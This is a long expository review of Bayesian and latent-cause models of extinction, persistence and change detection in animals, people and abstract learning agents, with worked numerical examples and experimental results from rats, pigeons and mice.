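The outcome is 1 for a reward and 0 for a failure. The result is a leaky average, in which each observation counts about 2α/3 times as much as the next one.

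Yu and Cohen looked for this pattern in an earlier experiment in which people pressed buttons to show whether a letter "o" on the screen was small or large. The order was random, but people still responded faster when a stimulus continued a run of repetitions or alternations. Somebody with fixed beliefs would gradually learn that repetitions and alternations are equally common, and would then react less to runs. In fact the effect was as strong in the last 720 trials as in the first 840. The influence of past trials shrank by a factor of 0.57 per trial, from which Yu and Cohen inferred an α of 0.77. These people responded as if the world changed about once every four trials. (The two-thirds rule would turn 0.57 into an α of 0.86. Yu and Cohen used a numerical fit, because the rule makes the decay too fast when stability is high.)

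They also mention that the effect persists when people are told outright that the order is random. Perhaps people don't believe the experimenter, but the forgetting may also have nothing to do with a belief in change.

Prat-Carrabin, Meyniel and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction*, derived the same leaky average from a limit on precision. Their participants guessed which of two rods lightning would strike next. The probabilities stayed constant for blocks of 400 trials, and participants only watched the first 200. A new town on the screen marked each new set of probabilities. People were still more likely to choose a rod if lightning had just struck it, at every probability from 0.05 to 0.95.

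In the model that best matched the details of their guesses, precise beliefs carry a penalty, so a person settles for a belief close to the Bayesian one but less sharp. If λ is the weight of the penalty, the best compromise is to raise the Bayesian posterior to the power 1/(1 + λ) after every observation. Each repetition of this step weakens the influence of old observations further, so their influence decays exponentially. A λ of about 0.75 reproduces Yu and Cohen's factor of 0.57, even though the person believes that the world is perfectly stable.

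The two explanations lead to the same calculation for this kind of task, as Prat-Carrabin and colleagues acknowledged in their published replies to the reviewers of *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction*. They suggested distinguishing the explanations by showing people all the observations at once. Nothing can change within a single display, so people who discount old evidence because they expect change should estimate the probabilities correctly. If precision is the problem, their beliefs should remain too vague.

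The difference matters for explaining why an agent stops. Suppose an agent assumes the lever will never break but gradually forgets the past, so that old rewards count half as much after every 30 presses. Its estimate of the reward rate falls from 0.1 to 0.02 after about 70 failures. Forgetting alone makes it quit about as soon as an agent that expects breaks.

### Learning how often things change

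An agent can also learn the rate of change. Suppose it starts with a beta distribution over the hazard rate with a = 1 and b = 99, so its first estimate is 1/100. If it then sees the lever work for 1,000 presses, the estimate falls to 1/1,100. With the other numbers as before, it should now accept 58 failures instead of 33. The first break nearly doubles the estimate, to 2/1,101.

The agent doesn't see the breaks and has to infer both when they happen and how often. Yu and Cohen modeled an ideal observer that does this by keeping a joint distribution over α and γ. They also tried a simpler method, which slightly adjusts the estimate of α after each outcome in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Both methods worked, but they were very slow to detect that a sequence was completely random, and the simpler one needed tens of thousands of trials. If the rate seems to jump at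 nearly every step, past outcomes carry hardly any information about it, and the agent can't tell a jump every 1.15 trials from one every 1.16. This may be why people still reacted to runs after a few hundred trials.

Rats learn about the rate of change much faster when changes are large. *Extinction from a rationalist perspective* (Gallistel, 2012) describes an experiment in which rats moved between two levers that delivered rewarding brain stimulation at unpredictable times. The rats divided their time between the levers in proportion to the income from each. The ratio of incomes stayed the same for 30 daily sessions, then changed halfway through the next, in some cases from 4:1 to 1:4. One rat took about 230 rounds of visits to adjust fully. Later the ratio changed between sessions and again at a random moment within each session. After four or five such changes, the rats adjusted within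 a few rounds. After another month at a constant ratio, they adjusted to the next change as slowly as to the first.

If the rats had simply become better at the task, they should have stayed quick, but they went back to adjusting slowly. Gallistel concludes that they had learned how long conditions tend to last. The odds formula does not predict such a large difference, though, because under it the time needed to detect a break depends only weakly on the hazard. Gallistel notes that even the slow adjustments began soon after the change, so stability seems to have affected how far the rats trusted the new ratio more than how quickly they noticed it.

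Animals may use surprise to judge how fast the world is changing. In *Bayesian theories of conditioning in a changing world*, Courville, Daw and Touretzky propose that an animal estimates both how strongly events are linked and how fast those links are changing. An event that was unlikely under the old estimates is evidence of fast change. This makes past experience less relevant, so the animal should give more weight to what happens next.

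They support this with experiments in Pavlovian conditioning, in which a cue signals an outcome regardless of what the animal does. Animals that already know that a tone predicts a shock learn little about a light that later accompanies the tone, because the light adds no information. But if the experimenters replace the shock with an equally unpleasant dunking in ice water when they add the light, the animals do learn about it. Surprise can also speed up learning that earlier experience would otherwise slow. Animals are slow to learn that a cue predicts a strong shock if the cue previously came only with a weak shock or only with nothing, but they learn quickly if it came first with a weak shock and then with nothing. If animals assumed that the world never changes, or always changes at the same speed, these surprises should not have affected how fast they learned.

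### Extinction after unreliable rewards

An animal that has learned to expect occasional failures should take longer to notice when rewards stop altogether. Psychologists have known since the late 1930s that animals trained with unreliable rewards keep responding for longer in extinction than animals trained with reliable ones. They call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect. The review *Avian Emotions* reports that the effect occurs in many species and under a wide range of conditions.

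The effect is hard to explain with theories in which every reward strengthens an association and every failure weakens it, because unreliable rewards should then produce a weaker association that disappears sooner. Courville and colleagues point out that it is also hard to explain with the theory that any mismatch between expectation and outcome speeds up learning, because an animal on unreliable rewards would be permanently surprised and should quickly learn that the rewards have ended.

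The best data come from experiments in which a key lit up before food arrived and pigeons came to peck it. Gallistel shows that the number of unrewarded trials before the birds stopped pecking was roughly proportional to the number of trials per reward in training. Birds that had received food on one trial in ten took about ten times as many unrewarded trials to stop as birds that had received it on every trial. All the birds therefore stopped after about the same number of omitted rewards, meaning rewards they would have received if training had continued.

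The odds formula from the worked model gives a similar result. With a hazard of 0.001, these are the points at which a break becomes more likely than not:

| Share of trials rewarded | Unrewarded trials | Omitted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 1 in 3 | 15 | 5.0 |
| 1 in 10 | 44 | 4.4 |

But the formula assumes that the agent knows the payoff rate. Under that assumption, birds that had always received food should have stopped at the first failure, and they did not. A bird can't be sure from a finite number of rewards that the rate is exactly 1.

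Gallistel's derivation allows for this. He compares two descriptions of the bird's history. In one, food follows the light with the same unknown probability throughout. In the other, the probability changed at some point, so the description needs three numbers, which are the probabilities before and after the change and the time it happened. A Bayesian comparison averages each description's fit to the history over all the values its numbers could have had. Comparing only the best fits would find changes even where there were none, because three numbers can always be chosen to fit at least as well as one. Averaging corrects for this because many of the possible combinations of three numbers fit poorly, which lowers that description's average. Dividing the average for the description with a change by the average for the one without, then multiplying by the prior odds that a history of this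 length contains a change, gives the odds that a change has occurred.

As a simplified example, suppose food came on all of the first 96 trials and on neither of the next two, and that every probability of food was considered equally likely beforehand.

- If nothing changed, the history had a probability of 2/(97 × 98 × 99), or about 1 in 470,000.
- If the probability of food changed right after the last reward, the history had a probability of 1/97 × 1/3, or 1 in 291. This is 1,617 times higher.
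- The bird doesn't know when the change occurred. Spreading the bet over 97 possible moments reduces the factor of 1,617 to about 17.
- If one history in ten of this length contains a change, the prior odds are 1 to 9, and the final odds are about 1.9 to 1 in favour of a change.

After only one failure the final odds would have been about 0.06 to 1. (Counting changes at other moments raises both figures somewhat, but the odds still pass 1 at the second failure.)

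Gallistel ran the full calculation for rewards as rare as one in twelve trials. The number of failures needed to reach even odds rose roughly in proportion to the number of trials per reward, whether he assumed that changes were rare or common. He did not have to adjust the calculation to fit the pigeons' behaviour. The calculation is idealised in that it tests for a change only after the last reward, and no bird could know which reward was the last. A bird using the prior that changes are common would also have falsely detected many changes during training.

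The derivation explains why the number of omitted rewards is constant but, as Gallistel notes, not why it is so large. An ideal observer that had received food 96 times in a row would suspect a change after two failures. Gallistel (2025), in *Reconceptualized Associative Learning*, comes closer to the pigeons' behavior with a related calculation in which the bird waits for much stronger evidence, equivalent to odds of 100 to 1 that a change has occurred. But he assumed this threshold, so the calculation still does not predict the number of omissions.

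The potential loss from stopping too early gives an animal a reason to wait for strong evidence, but it does little to explain how many times animals respond in extinction experiments. In the worked model with p = 0.1, the far-sighted agent stops after 53 failures, or 5.3 omitted rewards. If pressing took a tenth of the effort, it would stop after 75 failures.

### What animals learn from unrewarded trials

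Researchers disagree about what animals track to detect a change in reward, which might be rewards per minute or the share of trials that bring a reward. Harris, Kwok and Gottlieb (2019), in *The Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect Depends on Learning About Nonreinforced Trials*, trained rats with one cue that always brought one food pellet and another that always brought two. An animal that tracks the rate of food should notice sooner when the richer supply stops, but extinction did not differ reliably between the two cues. The same rats did show the partial reinforcement extinction effect when food followed one cue on half of its trials and another on all of them.

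This is evidence against tracking the rate of food, but not against the odds formula. In the formula, the odds that the lever is broken depend on whether each trial produced food, not on how much.

Other experiments by Harris and colleagues are harder to reconcile with this account. They trained rats with a cue A and with a combination of cues, AX. When AX was unreliable and A reliable, the rats kept responding to AX for longer, as expected. When A was unreliable and AX reliable, responding to A and AX died out equally slowly. Food had always followed AX, so a rat that tracked A and AX separately should have noticed quickly when it stopped. Harris and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on what rats learn about unrewarded trials. Rats that had learned to keep responding to A despite unrewarded trials also did so when X was present.

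A rat that makes inferences could behave this way if it attributed failures to A and expected them wherever A appeared. That assumption is reasonable, but it has to be added to the change-detection account, which does not specify how experience with one cue should carry over to another.

The results also vary between species. In *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning*, Sanderson, Austen and colleagues (2025) gave mice one cue that lasted 20 seconds on average and always ended with food, and another that lasted 10 seconds on average and ended with food half of the time, so both delivered food at the same rate per second. Once the food stopped, responding to the two cues declined at the same speed, whereas rats in similar experiments persist for longer with the unreliable cue. The mice had noticed the difference in reliability, because they searched more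 for food just after the reliable cue ended, but it did not affect how long they persisted. *No effect of partial reinforcement on fear extinction learning and memory* reports that mice of the same strain did not persist longer in fearing an unreliable cue either, although Sanderson and colleagues cite other studies of mice that did find greater persistence after unreliable cues.

Gallistel originally left open whether animals track time or trials. In his 2025 paper, he accepts that the share of rewarded trials drives extinction when food always comes at the end of a cue. His account now fits the results from rats, but not those from Sanderson and colleagues' mice.

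The main alternative to change detection is a theory that the psychologist John Capaldi proposed in 1966. As *Learning about trial sequences disrupts the partial reinforcement extinction effect* (Jiao and Harris, 2024) explains it, animals trained with unreliable rewards learn that a run of failures tends to come before a reward. When extinction begins, the memory of recent failures encourages them to keep responding. Animals trained with reliable rewards have never had the chance to learn this. In this theory, the animal doesn't need to estimate the hazard or consider that the world might have changed. An even simpler mechanism may be enough. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* describes a simulated agent that distinguished situations by the time since its last reward, and it also persisted longer after unreliable rewards.

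A similar idea accounts for some human choices. In *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis* (2013), people chose between an option that the experimenters promoted with rewards and an alternative. Unreliable rewards made people somewhat more likely to keep choosing the promoted option after the rewards stopped, but this effect was much smaller than the reduction in how often they chose it during training. The data fitted a model in which people recall earlier occasions when the previous four outcomes were the same as the latest four, and choose what worked best then. People trained with reliable rewards have no memories of what follows four failures in a row.

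*The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis* set out to explain why unreliable rewards seem less useful outside the laboratory. It cites field research in which tree planters were less productive when they were rewarded only some of the time. The planters were still being rewarded, so we can learn little from this about persistence after rewards stop. The laboratory result about alternatives is more relevant. Unreliable rewards helped overall when the alternative was unattractive and did harm when it was attractive. A better alternative also shortens persistence in the worked model.

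### Lever presses that outlast the search for food

Gallistel explains the large number of omitted rewards by proposing that animals keep responding after they have detected the change. His evidence comes from an unpublished experiment with mice. A lever came out of the wall next to a food hopper and went back in ten seconds later, when a pellet dropped into the hopper. The mice did not have to do anything to get the pellet, but they eventually began to press the lever and poke their noses into the hopper while they waited.

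One group of mice had received a pellet on every training trial. When the pellets stopped, these mice soon and abruptly quit poking into the hopper, but they kept pressing the lever for much longer. Another group had received a pellet on only 12 of the 40 trials in each session. These mice took longer to give up both responses, but they too stopped poking well before they stopped pressing, and several pressed the lever faster than before when extinction began. The mice differed a great deal in how much they pressed and poked.

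A mouse that has stopped looking in the hopper has presumably noticed that the food is gone. If so, ignorance of the change can't explain why it still presses the lever. Gallistel proposes that the two responses serve different purposes. He calls poking into the hopper "harvesting", which is pointless unless there is food to collect. He calls pressing the lever "foraging", a way to find out how far the supply has fallen and whether it has recovered.

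Foraging in this sense resembles the occasional checks on the lever that repairs itself. In the mouse experiment, however, the pellets never depended on pressing. A mouse could find out whether the food had returned by looking in the hopper, and it learned nothing more by pressing the lever. Gallistel generally explains such cases by saying that animals bring strategies to the laboratory that evolved under other conditions and need not be optimal in the experiment. He may be right, but these data would look much the same if the sight of the lever simply triggered pressing.

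If the foraging explanation is right, checks should become rarer over time, because the longer the food has been gone, the longer the shortage is likely to last. Gallistel suggests that the frequency of checks should fall in inverse proportion to the time since the last reward. He also suggests that they should come at random intervals, because an animal that checked at regular intervals could misjudge a food supply that also came and went regularly. In 2012 he knew of no published test. He advised testing the prediction on individual animals, because a curve averaged across animals may not have the same shape as the individual curves.

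## Hidden causes: suspending an action without unlearning it

An animal that has stopped pressing a lever may still remember that the lever used to work. An agent that tracks a single payoff rate can't represent this, because every failure lowers the same estimate that earlier rewards raised. A latent-cause learner can, because it assumes that unobserved conditions of the world (latent causes) produce what it experiences, and it keeps separate expectations for each one. When the lever stops delivering food, the learner may infer that a new condition has taken over and stop pressing, without revising what it expects under the old condition.

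In the worked model, the agent knew from the start that the lever had two such conditions, intact and broken. A latent-cause learner also has to work out how many conditions there are.

Psychologists became interested in this idea because extinguished responses come back. In a 1979 experiment by Mark Bouton and Robert Bolles, rats learned to fear a signal in box A, then lost the fear in box B, where no shocks followed the signal. The fear returned in box A and in an unfamiliar box C, but not in box B. Psychologists call this renewal, and it should not happen if extinction simply erases what the animal has learned.

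### Sorting trials into causes

Gershman, Blei and Niv, in *Context, Learning, and Extinction*, explained renewal in 2010 with a model of an animal that sorts its trials into groups, one for each cause. The model has four steps:

1. Before looking at a new trial, the animal expects common causes to recur. If cause k has produced N_k of the t trials so far, it produces the next one with probability N_k/(t + α). A completely new cause produces it with probability α/(t + α).
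2. Each cause has its own probabilities of producing each feature of a trial, such as a reward or a particular box. The animal starts out considering all values of these probabilities equally likely. If a feature has two possible values, and a cause has produced one of them n times in N trials, the chance that it does so again is (n + 1)/(N + 2). For a new cause, the chance is 1/2.
3. Multiplying the prior by the likelihoods and rescaling gives the posterior probability of each way of sorting the trials.
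4. To predict a reward, the animal averages the predictions of all the causes, weighted by how likely each is to be active in the current surroundings.

The prior in step 1 is a Chinese restaurant process, named after an analogy in which observations are customers and causes are tables in a restaurant with unlimited tables. Each new observation is assigned to an existing cause with a probability proportional to the number of observations already assigned to it, or to a new cause with a probability proportional to α. If α is zero, one cause explains everything. The higher α is, the more readily the animal infers new causes.

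### A failure after fifty rewards

Suppose α = 1, a lever in box A has paid on all 50 presses, and the agent attributes all of them to one cause. The features are the outcome (pellet or no pellet) and the box (A or B). Now a press in box A fails:

- old cause: 50/51 × 1/52 × 51/52 ≈ 0.0185
- new cause: 1/51 × 1/2 × 1/2 ≈ 0.0049

The probability of a new cause is therefore 0.0049/0.0234, or 21%. If the failure happens in box B, the last factor for the old cause falls from 51/52 to 1/52, and the probability of a new cause rises to 93%.

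With more than one failure, the calculation must cover every way of dividing the failures between the old cause and new ones. The table shows the probability that a new cause produced the latest failure. The last column is for a lever that worked on only 25 of its first 50 presses.

| Failures in a row | Reliable lever, same box | Reliable lever, new box | Unreliable lever, same box |
|---|---|---|---|
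| 1 | 21% | 93% | 1% |
| 2 | 17% | 97% | 1% |
| 3 | 14% | 98% | 1% |

In the same box, the learner attributes the failures to the old cause. An unreliable lever already fails sometimes, so another failure is no reason to suspect a new cause. Even for the reliable lever, the probability of a new cause falls with each failure, because each failure attributed to the old cause makes that cause a better explanation of the next one.

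This happens because the restaurant prior doesn't depend on the order of trials, so the learner uses only the totals, like the fixed-belief agent. If the learner attributes every failure to the old cause, the expected chance of a reward after n failures is 51/(52 + n). At a cost of 0.02 per press, pressing remains worthwhile for nearly 2,500 failures.

One form of persistence comes from being slow to infer a new cause. This is rational given the evidence if the agent expects few causes, but it depends heavily on α. At α = 10, the first failure in the same box would already make a new cause 73% likely.

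An agent may also resume an action that no longer works when it returns to earlier surroundings. Suppose the agent sees 20 failures in box B and attributes them all to a new cause. It then expects a press to work with probability 0.10 in box B but 0.96 in box A, whereas a learner with a single success rate would expect 0.71 in both. The agent should therefore start pressing again when it returns to box A. If the lever there has broken in the meantime without the agent observing it, the agent will press a broken lever after apparently having learned not to, because it has never seen a press fail in box A.

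### What the model gets right and wrong

In the 2010 model, a simulated animal had 20 training trials in box A, then 50 extinction trials in box B. Its response returned when it was put back in box A, an effect called renewal. The response also partly returned in the unfamiliar box C, because there the animal divided its belief between the two causes.

The model may also explain why very young rats don't show renewal. Rats that went through both training and extinction before they were about 22 days old did not start responding again in the training box, but rats that were older at extinction did. Gershman and colleagues reproduced this by setting α to zero for the early days, so that the young rat could not infer new causes. They proposed that damage to the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, has the same effect. One experiment found that such damage impaired renewal, but two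 earlier ones, using other kinds of damage, found renewal intact.

An earlier model that Redish, Jensen, Johnson and Kurth-Nelson published in 2007 also lets an animal create new states. Each state has a prototype, a typical combination of surroundings, cue, reward and time since the last reward. An observation that doesn't match any prototype closely enough creates a new state, and a run of disappointing outcomes makes this more likely. The animal then learns the value of pressing separately in each state. This produces renewal in box A, but Gershman and colleagues point out two failures:

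- Animals are slow to learn that a tone predicts a reward if they have often heard it without one. They are less slow if the rewarded trials take place in a new box, which suggests that they have inferred a new state. But the rewards come as a pleasant surprise, and in the 2007 model only disappointments encourage new states.
- New states start with a value of zero, so the model can't explain why responding returns in an unfamiliar box.

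Unlike the 2007 model, the 2010 model produces the partial reinforcement extinction effect only if it is given an extra feature that differs between training and extinction. It also doesn't explain spontaneous recovery, in which an extinguished response returns just because time has passed.

### Causes that last

The agent is insensitive to runs of failures and shows no spontaneous recovery because it assumes that the order and timing of trials don't matter. Suppose instead that each trial has the same cause as the previous one with probability 0.95, and otherwise draws its cause from the restaurant prior. For the reliable lever in the same box, the probability that a new cause produced the latest failure is 1% after one failure, 13% after two, 60% after three and 93% after four. The agent dismisses a single failure more readily than before, but a run of failures now convinces it that the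 cause has changed.

*The computational nature of memory modification* (Gershman, Monfils and colleagues, 2017) builds timing into the prior differently. Each past trial counts towards its cause in proportion to 1 divided by the time since that trial. Suppose an animal has equally many training and extinction trials, one day apart, and attributes them to two separate causes. One day after extinction, the training trials count half as much as the extinction trials, so the old cause has a prior probability of 1/3, ignoring the possibility of a third cause. After 30 days the weights are 1/31 and 1/30, and the probability is 49%. The animal has learned nothing new, but the two sets of trials are now almost equally old. For the lever, this would mean that an agent that has given up should try again after a long break.

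### Thinning out the shocks

How much an agent unlearns depends on which cause it thinks produced the outcome. *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* (Berwian, Hitchock and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a learner that assigns a probability of 0.8 to one cause and 0.2 to another, and revises its expectations for each in proportion to that probability. If an abrupt change makes a new cause very likely, the expectation tied to the old cause hardly changes and can return later. A change gradual enough that the learner still attributes it to the old cause should lead to unlearning.

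*Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* tested this prediction in rats. All the rats first heard a tone three times, each time with a shock at the end. The next day they heard it 24 more times. One group received no more shocks. A second received shocks on trials 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, so that they became rarer. A third received shocks on trials 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15, so that they became more frequent. No group received shocks on the last nine trials.

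In one experiment the researchers tested the rats' fear 30 days later. In the other, they gave different rats two shocks without the tone on the day after extinction, and tested them a day later. The table shows how much of the tone the rats spent frozen in fear:

| Shocks during extinction | End of extinction | 30 days later | End of extinction | After reminder shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 28% | 13% | 54% |
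| Increasingly rare | 30% | 22% | 26% | 32% |
| Increasingly frequent | 27% | 34% | 23% | 56% |

Fear returned least in the rats whose shocks had become rarer. The comparison with the third group is the most informative because both groups received five shocks, four of them on the same trials. The differences after 30 days were modest, with 15 or 16 rats per group. They were larger after the reminder shocks, but the groups in that test also differed in how much they froze before the tone began, so fear of the box may explain part of the difference.

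The theory had inspired the experiment, but the original model could not reproduce the difference between the two groups that received shocks. Song, Jones and colleagues (2022) needed several more assumptions to reproduce it in *Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference*. The simulated rats had to give recent trials more weight, both when judging which cause was active and when estimating how often each cause produced shocks. Between sessions, they had to settle on the most likely way of sorting the trials by cause and forget the alternatives.

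The simulated rats also repeated their action from the previous trial with probability 0.7, regardless of what they now expected. Without this rule, a single tone without a shock in the final test convinced them that they were safe, and their fear vanished much faster than that of the real rats. So even this account of persistent fear relies partly on repetition that inference doesn't explain. Song and colleagues adjusted the model's settings to match the results, and it reproduced only the ranking of the groups. It did not predict the overall rise in fear in the group whose shocks became more frequent.

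Fear can also return in models without latent causes. In *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022) assume that the surroundings during extinction become a safety signal. The signal cancels the animal's fear and so protects the association between tone and shock from further unlearning. Fear returns when the animal leaves those surroundings, or when the safety signal fades with time. If spontaneous recovery comes from a fading safety signal, it should be weaker when the animal is tested outside the extinction box. They believed nobody had tested this prediction.

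### From fear to chosen actions

Most of this evidence comes from Pavlovian experiments, in which a rat hears the tone whether or not it freezes, so every trial gives it evidence about the active cause. A rat trained on a lever gets this evidence only while it keeps pressing. Inferring a new cause protects the old expectation from being unlearned, but an agent that stops acting as a result may not notice that the old cause has returned.

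One simple rule for deciding when to act despite doubt is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a payoff rate at random from its current beliefs and acts as if that rate were correct. Suppose it has inferred a new cause, under which it has seen only failures, and each press carries a penalty of 0.02. The agent presses if the rate it draws is above 0.02, which happens with probability 0.98ⁿ⁺¹ after n failures. This is 65% after 20 failures, 13% after 100 and 2% after 200. Pressing becomes rarer but never stops completely, so the agent can still discover that the lever works again. The rule is not Bayes-optimal in general, because it doesn't calculate how much the information from a press is worth.

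In simulations of rats choosing between the arms of a T-shaped maze, Thompson sampling worked well with a restaurant prior in which causes tend to last. Although the simulated rats considered only one hypothesis about the current context at a time, they reproduced spontaneous recovery and the effect of unreliable rewards on extinction. Both effects therefore extend to chosen actions, at least in theory.

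People also have to detect hidden changes when they choose between actions. In an experiment from *Reasoning, Learning, and Creativity*, 22 people saw one of three digits on each trial and pressed one of four buttons. The best button for each digit was rewarded 90% of the time and the others 10%. Every 36 to 54 trials, the best buttons changed without warning. People chose correctly on about 2% of trials just after a change, and needed about 30 trials to reach 90%. An ideal observer would also persist at first. If changes came about every 45 trials, it would put the probability of a change at only about 17% after the previously best button failed once, and about 68% after it failed twice in a row.

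Renewal carries over less reliably. *Emergence of complex dynamics of choice due to repeated exposures to extinction* reports abrupt changes in animals' choices during extinction, which would fit a sudden switch to a new cause, but it found no renewal. It suggests this is because animals associate their surroundings directly with particular responses, including responses other than the one that was previously rewarded.

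An agent can also show renewal without an explicit model of causes. *Context-dependent extinction learning emerging from raw sensory inputs* describes a neural network that replayed stored experiences and learned the values of actions from raw sensory input. It started responding again when it returned to the training surroundings. Its internal representations of the different surroundings had formed separate clusters, although nobody had programmed it to infer hidden causes.

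### A challenge from unpaired rewards

Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, argue that latent-cause models are wrong about when animals unlearn. In their theory, an animal stores how often a cue came before a reward, and not how often a reward followed the cue. It then uses Bayes' rule to predict the reward:

P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

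During ordinary extinction there are no rewards, so P(reward) falls to zero and the animal stops responding. But P(cue | reward) can change only when a reward arrives, so the memory survives without a second cause. The animal loses the memory only if it receives rewards that the cue did not precede.

Jeong and colleagues trained mice with two tones, A and B, each followed by sugar water half of the time. The mice licked in anticipation. Each group then went through a different procedure before both tones went unrewarded and, finally, the original rewards resumed:

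| Group | Procedure for extinguishing A | Relearning of A | Relearning of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A without reward | fast | fast |
| 2 | A without reward, mixed with rewarded B trials | slow | fast |
| 3 | A without reward for five days, then only rewarded B trials | slow | fast |
| 4 | A without reward, then rewards without any tone | slow | slow |

Group 3's results are the hardest for latent-cause models to explain. For the first five days, this group was trained the same way as group 1, so the mice should have inferred a new cause and kept their old memory of A. The later rewards after B should not have affected that memory, but the mice relearned A slowly. In another experiment, researchers repeated the group 2 procedure but suppressed the mice's dopamine neurons whenever a reward followed B. These mice relearned A quickly, as the theory predicts if dopamine controls learning at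 the time of a reward.

The Bayesian latent-cause models that Jeong and colleagues simulated did not reproduce the difference between groups 1 and 2. The 2007 state-splitting model did, because the rewarded B trials led the simulated mouse to infer that it was still in the training state, where it unlearned A. That model could not explain the dopamine results, though Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that this may be due to details of its implementation.

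The 2010 model does not support one possible defense of latent causes, that the later B trials changed the old cause by teaching the mice that it usually comes with B and rarely with A. In that model, the extra trials make the old cause more common by about as much as they make A less typical of it, so a trial with A is about as strong evidence for the old cause as before. The defense might work in a model that gives recent trials more weight, but someone would have to show this by simulation.

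The mice also probably kept some memory of A. In group 2, 40% of the mice never started licking for A again, and the control mice in the dopamine experiment relearned A more slowly than they had first learned it. A mouse with no memory of A should learn about it as quickly as a new mouse would. Jeong and colleagues suggest that the mice were hesitant to rely on an association they had once unlearned, but that would require them to remember something about it.

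Their theory offers another explanation of the gradual extinction experiment. Rats whose shocks became rarer may have learned that shocks are rare in general, which would reduce their fear even if they still remembered that the tone came before shocks. If the theory also applies to levers, a silent failure, however long, would leave intact the agent's memory that pressing produces pellets. Pellets that arrive without a press would weaken that memory.

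## When rewards keep coming without the action

An agent can learn from free pellets only if it stops pressing the lever for long enough to notice them. In extinction, every press tests whether the lever still works, so an agent that keeps pressing gathers the evidence that will eventually make it stop. When pellets become free, however, a press is followed by a pellet as often as before. Suppose the probability of a pellet after a press is 0.2 whether the link between them is intact or degraded. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds of degradation by 0.2/0.2 after a rewarded press and by 0.8/0.8 after an unrewarded one. Both ratios equal 1, so no number of presses changes the agent's belief.

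### What a pause is worth

Suppose a step without acting brings a reward with probability 0.05 if the link is intact and 0.2 if it is degraded. A reward is worth 1 and acting costs 0.02. The average returns per step are:

| | Act | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Intact link | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Degraded link | 0.18 | 0.20 |

Refraining loses 0.13 if the link is intact and gains 0.02 if it is degraded. If we ignore what the agent might learn, it should refrain only if the probability of degradation exceeds 87% (odds of 0.13/0.02, or 6.5 to 1).

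Now suppose the agent starts with a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. A rough calculation shows what it would take to change its mind:

1. A reward during a pause multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.05 = 4, and an empty pause multiplies them by 0.8/0.95 ≈ 0.84. In natural logarithms, these are steps of +1.39 and −0.17.
2. If the link is degraded, the average step is 0.2 × 1.39 − 0.8 × 0.17 ≈ 0.14. (The unit of evidence on this scale is the nat.)
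3. Getting from 1/9 to 6.5 means multiplying the odds by 58.5, which takes 4.07 nats, or about 29 pauses.
4. The link is probably intact, in which case each pause loses 0.13. The expected loss is 0.9 × 29 × 0.13 ≈ 3.4.
5. Discovering a degraded link saves 0.02 per step, but there is only a 10% chance that there is anything to discover. The expected gain is 0.002 per step, so the test needs about 1,700 steps to repay its cost.

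This only approximates the full sequential solution, because it assumes that the agent always completes the 29 pauses and then knows the truth. The 29 pauses bring the odds to the threshold only on average, so the test would often miss a degraded link. It also wastes pauses, because an agent that sees one empty pause after another should stop the test early.

If the number of remaining steps is known and the link won't change again, the agent should do all its testing at the start, because acting teaches it nothing. The shortest worthwhile test begins with a single pause. If no reward comes, the agent returns to acting for good. If a reward comes, it keeps refraining until the odds fall back to where they started.

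If the link is intact, this test takes 1.73 pauses on average and loses 0.13 per pause. If the link is degraded, the first pause brings a reward with probability 0.2, and the odds then have about a three in four chance of never falling back. The agent therefore has a 15% chance of switching permanently to refraining. When these outcomes are weighted by the prior, the test breaks even at about 670 steps, well short of 1,700.

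With more time ahead, the agent should tolerate more empty pauses:

| Steps remaining | Empty pauses before the agent gives up, if no reward comes | Chance of missing a degraded link |
|---|---|---|
| 670 | 1 | 85% |
| 1,700 | 6 | 36% |
| 10,000 | 16 | 6% |

Not much is at stake. Over 1,700 steps an agent that never pauses earns 306 on average, and the best test adds about 0.9.

### When testing pays sooner

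If an intact link never pays without action, one free reward is decisive. An empty pause is also slightly stronger evidence than before, since it multiplies the odds by 0.8. But each pause now costs more if the link is intact. The table shows how the probabilities and costs affect the result, with the prior still at 10%:

| Reward without acting, intact link | Cost of acting | Odds above which refraining pays by itself | Steps needed for a test to pay |
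|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 6.5 | 670 |
| 0 | 0.02 | 9 | 400 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 40 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 1 | 41 |

The cost of acting matters most, because it is the only thing the agent saves by discovering that the link is degraded. If acting is free, the agent should never test.

These figures assume that any degradation has already happened. Suppose instead that the link starts intact and degrades with probability 0.001 per step. Unlike in the worked broken-lever model, a reward after acting does not reset the odds, so the agent becomes less confident that the link is intact even while rewards keep coming. After about 2,000 steps of continuous acting, the probability of degradation passes 87%, and the agent should stop acting even if it places no value on information.

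### Settling for an inferior action

An agent that never tests whether its action is still needed may keep acting for nothing indefinitely. Economists call this incomplete learning and have shown that it can happen under an optimal policy. The classic result is in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974). A bandit problem is a repeated choice between options with unknown payoff rates. In Rothschild's version, a seller chooses among a finite number of prices without knowing how likely customers are to buy at each. The seller discounts future profits and experiments optimally, yet may never learn which price is best, because at some point the expected benefit of another experiment is smaller than the profit the seller would give up to run it.

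*Greedy Strategies* describes a different failure, in which a learner always picks the action with the highest estimated payoff. A few unlucky early results can make the best action look bad, and the learner never tries it again. This learner mistakenly ignores the value of information. Rothschild's seller takes that value into account but may still stop too soon, judged by what an informed observer knows.

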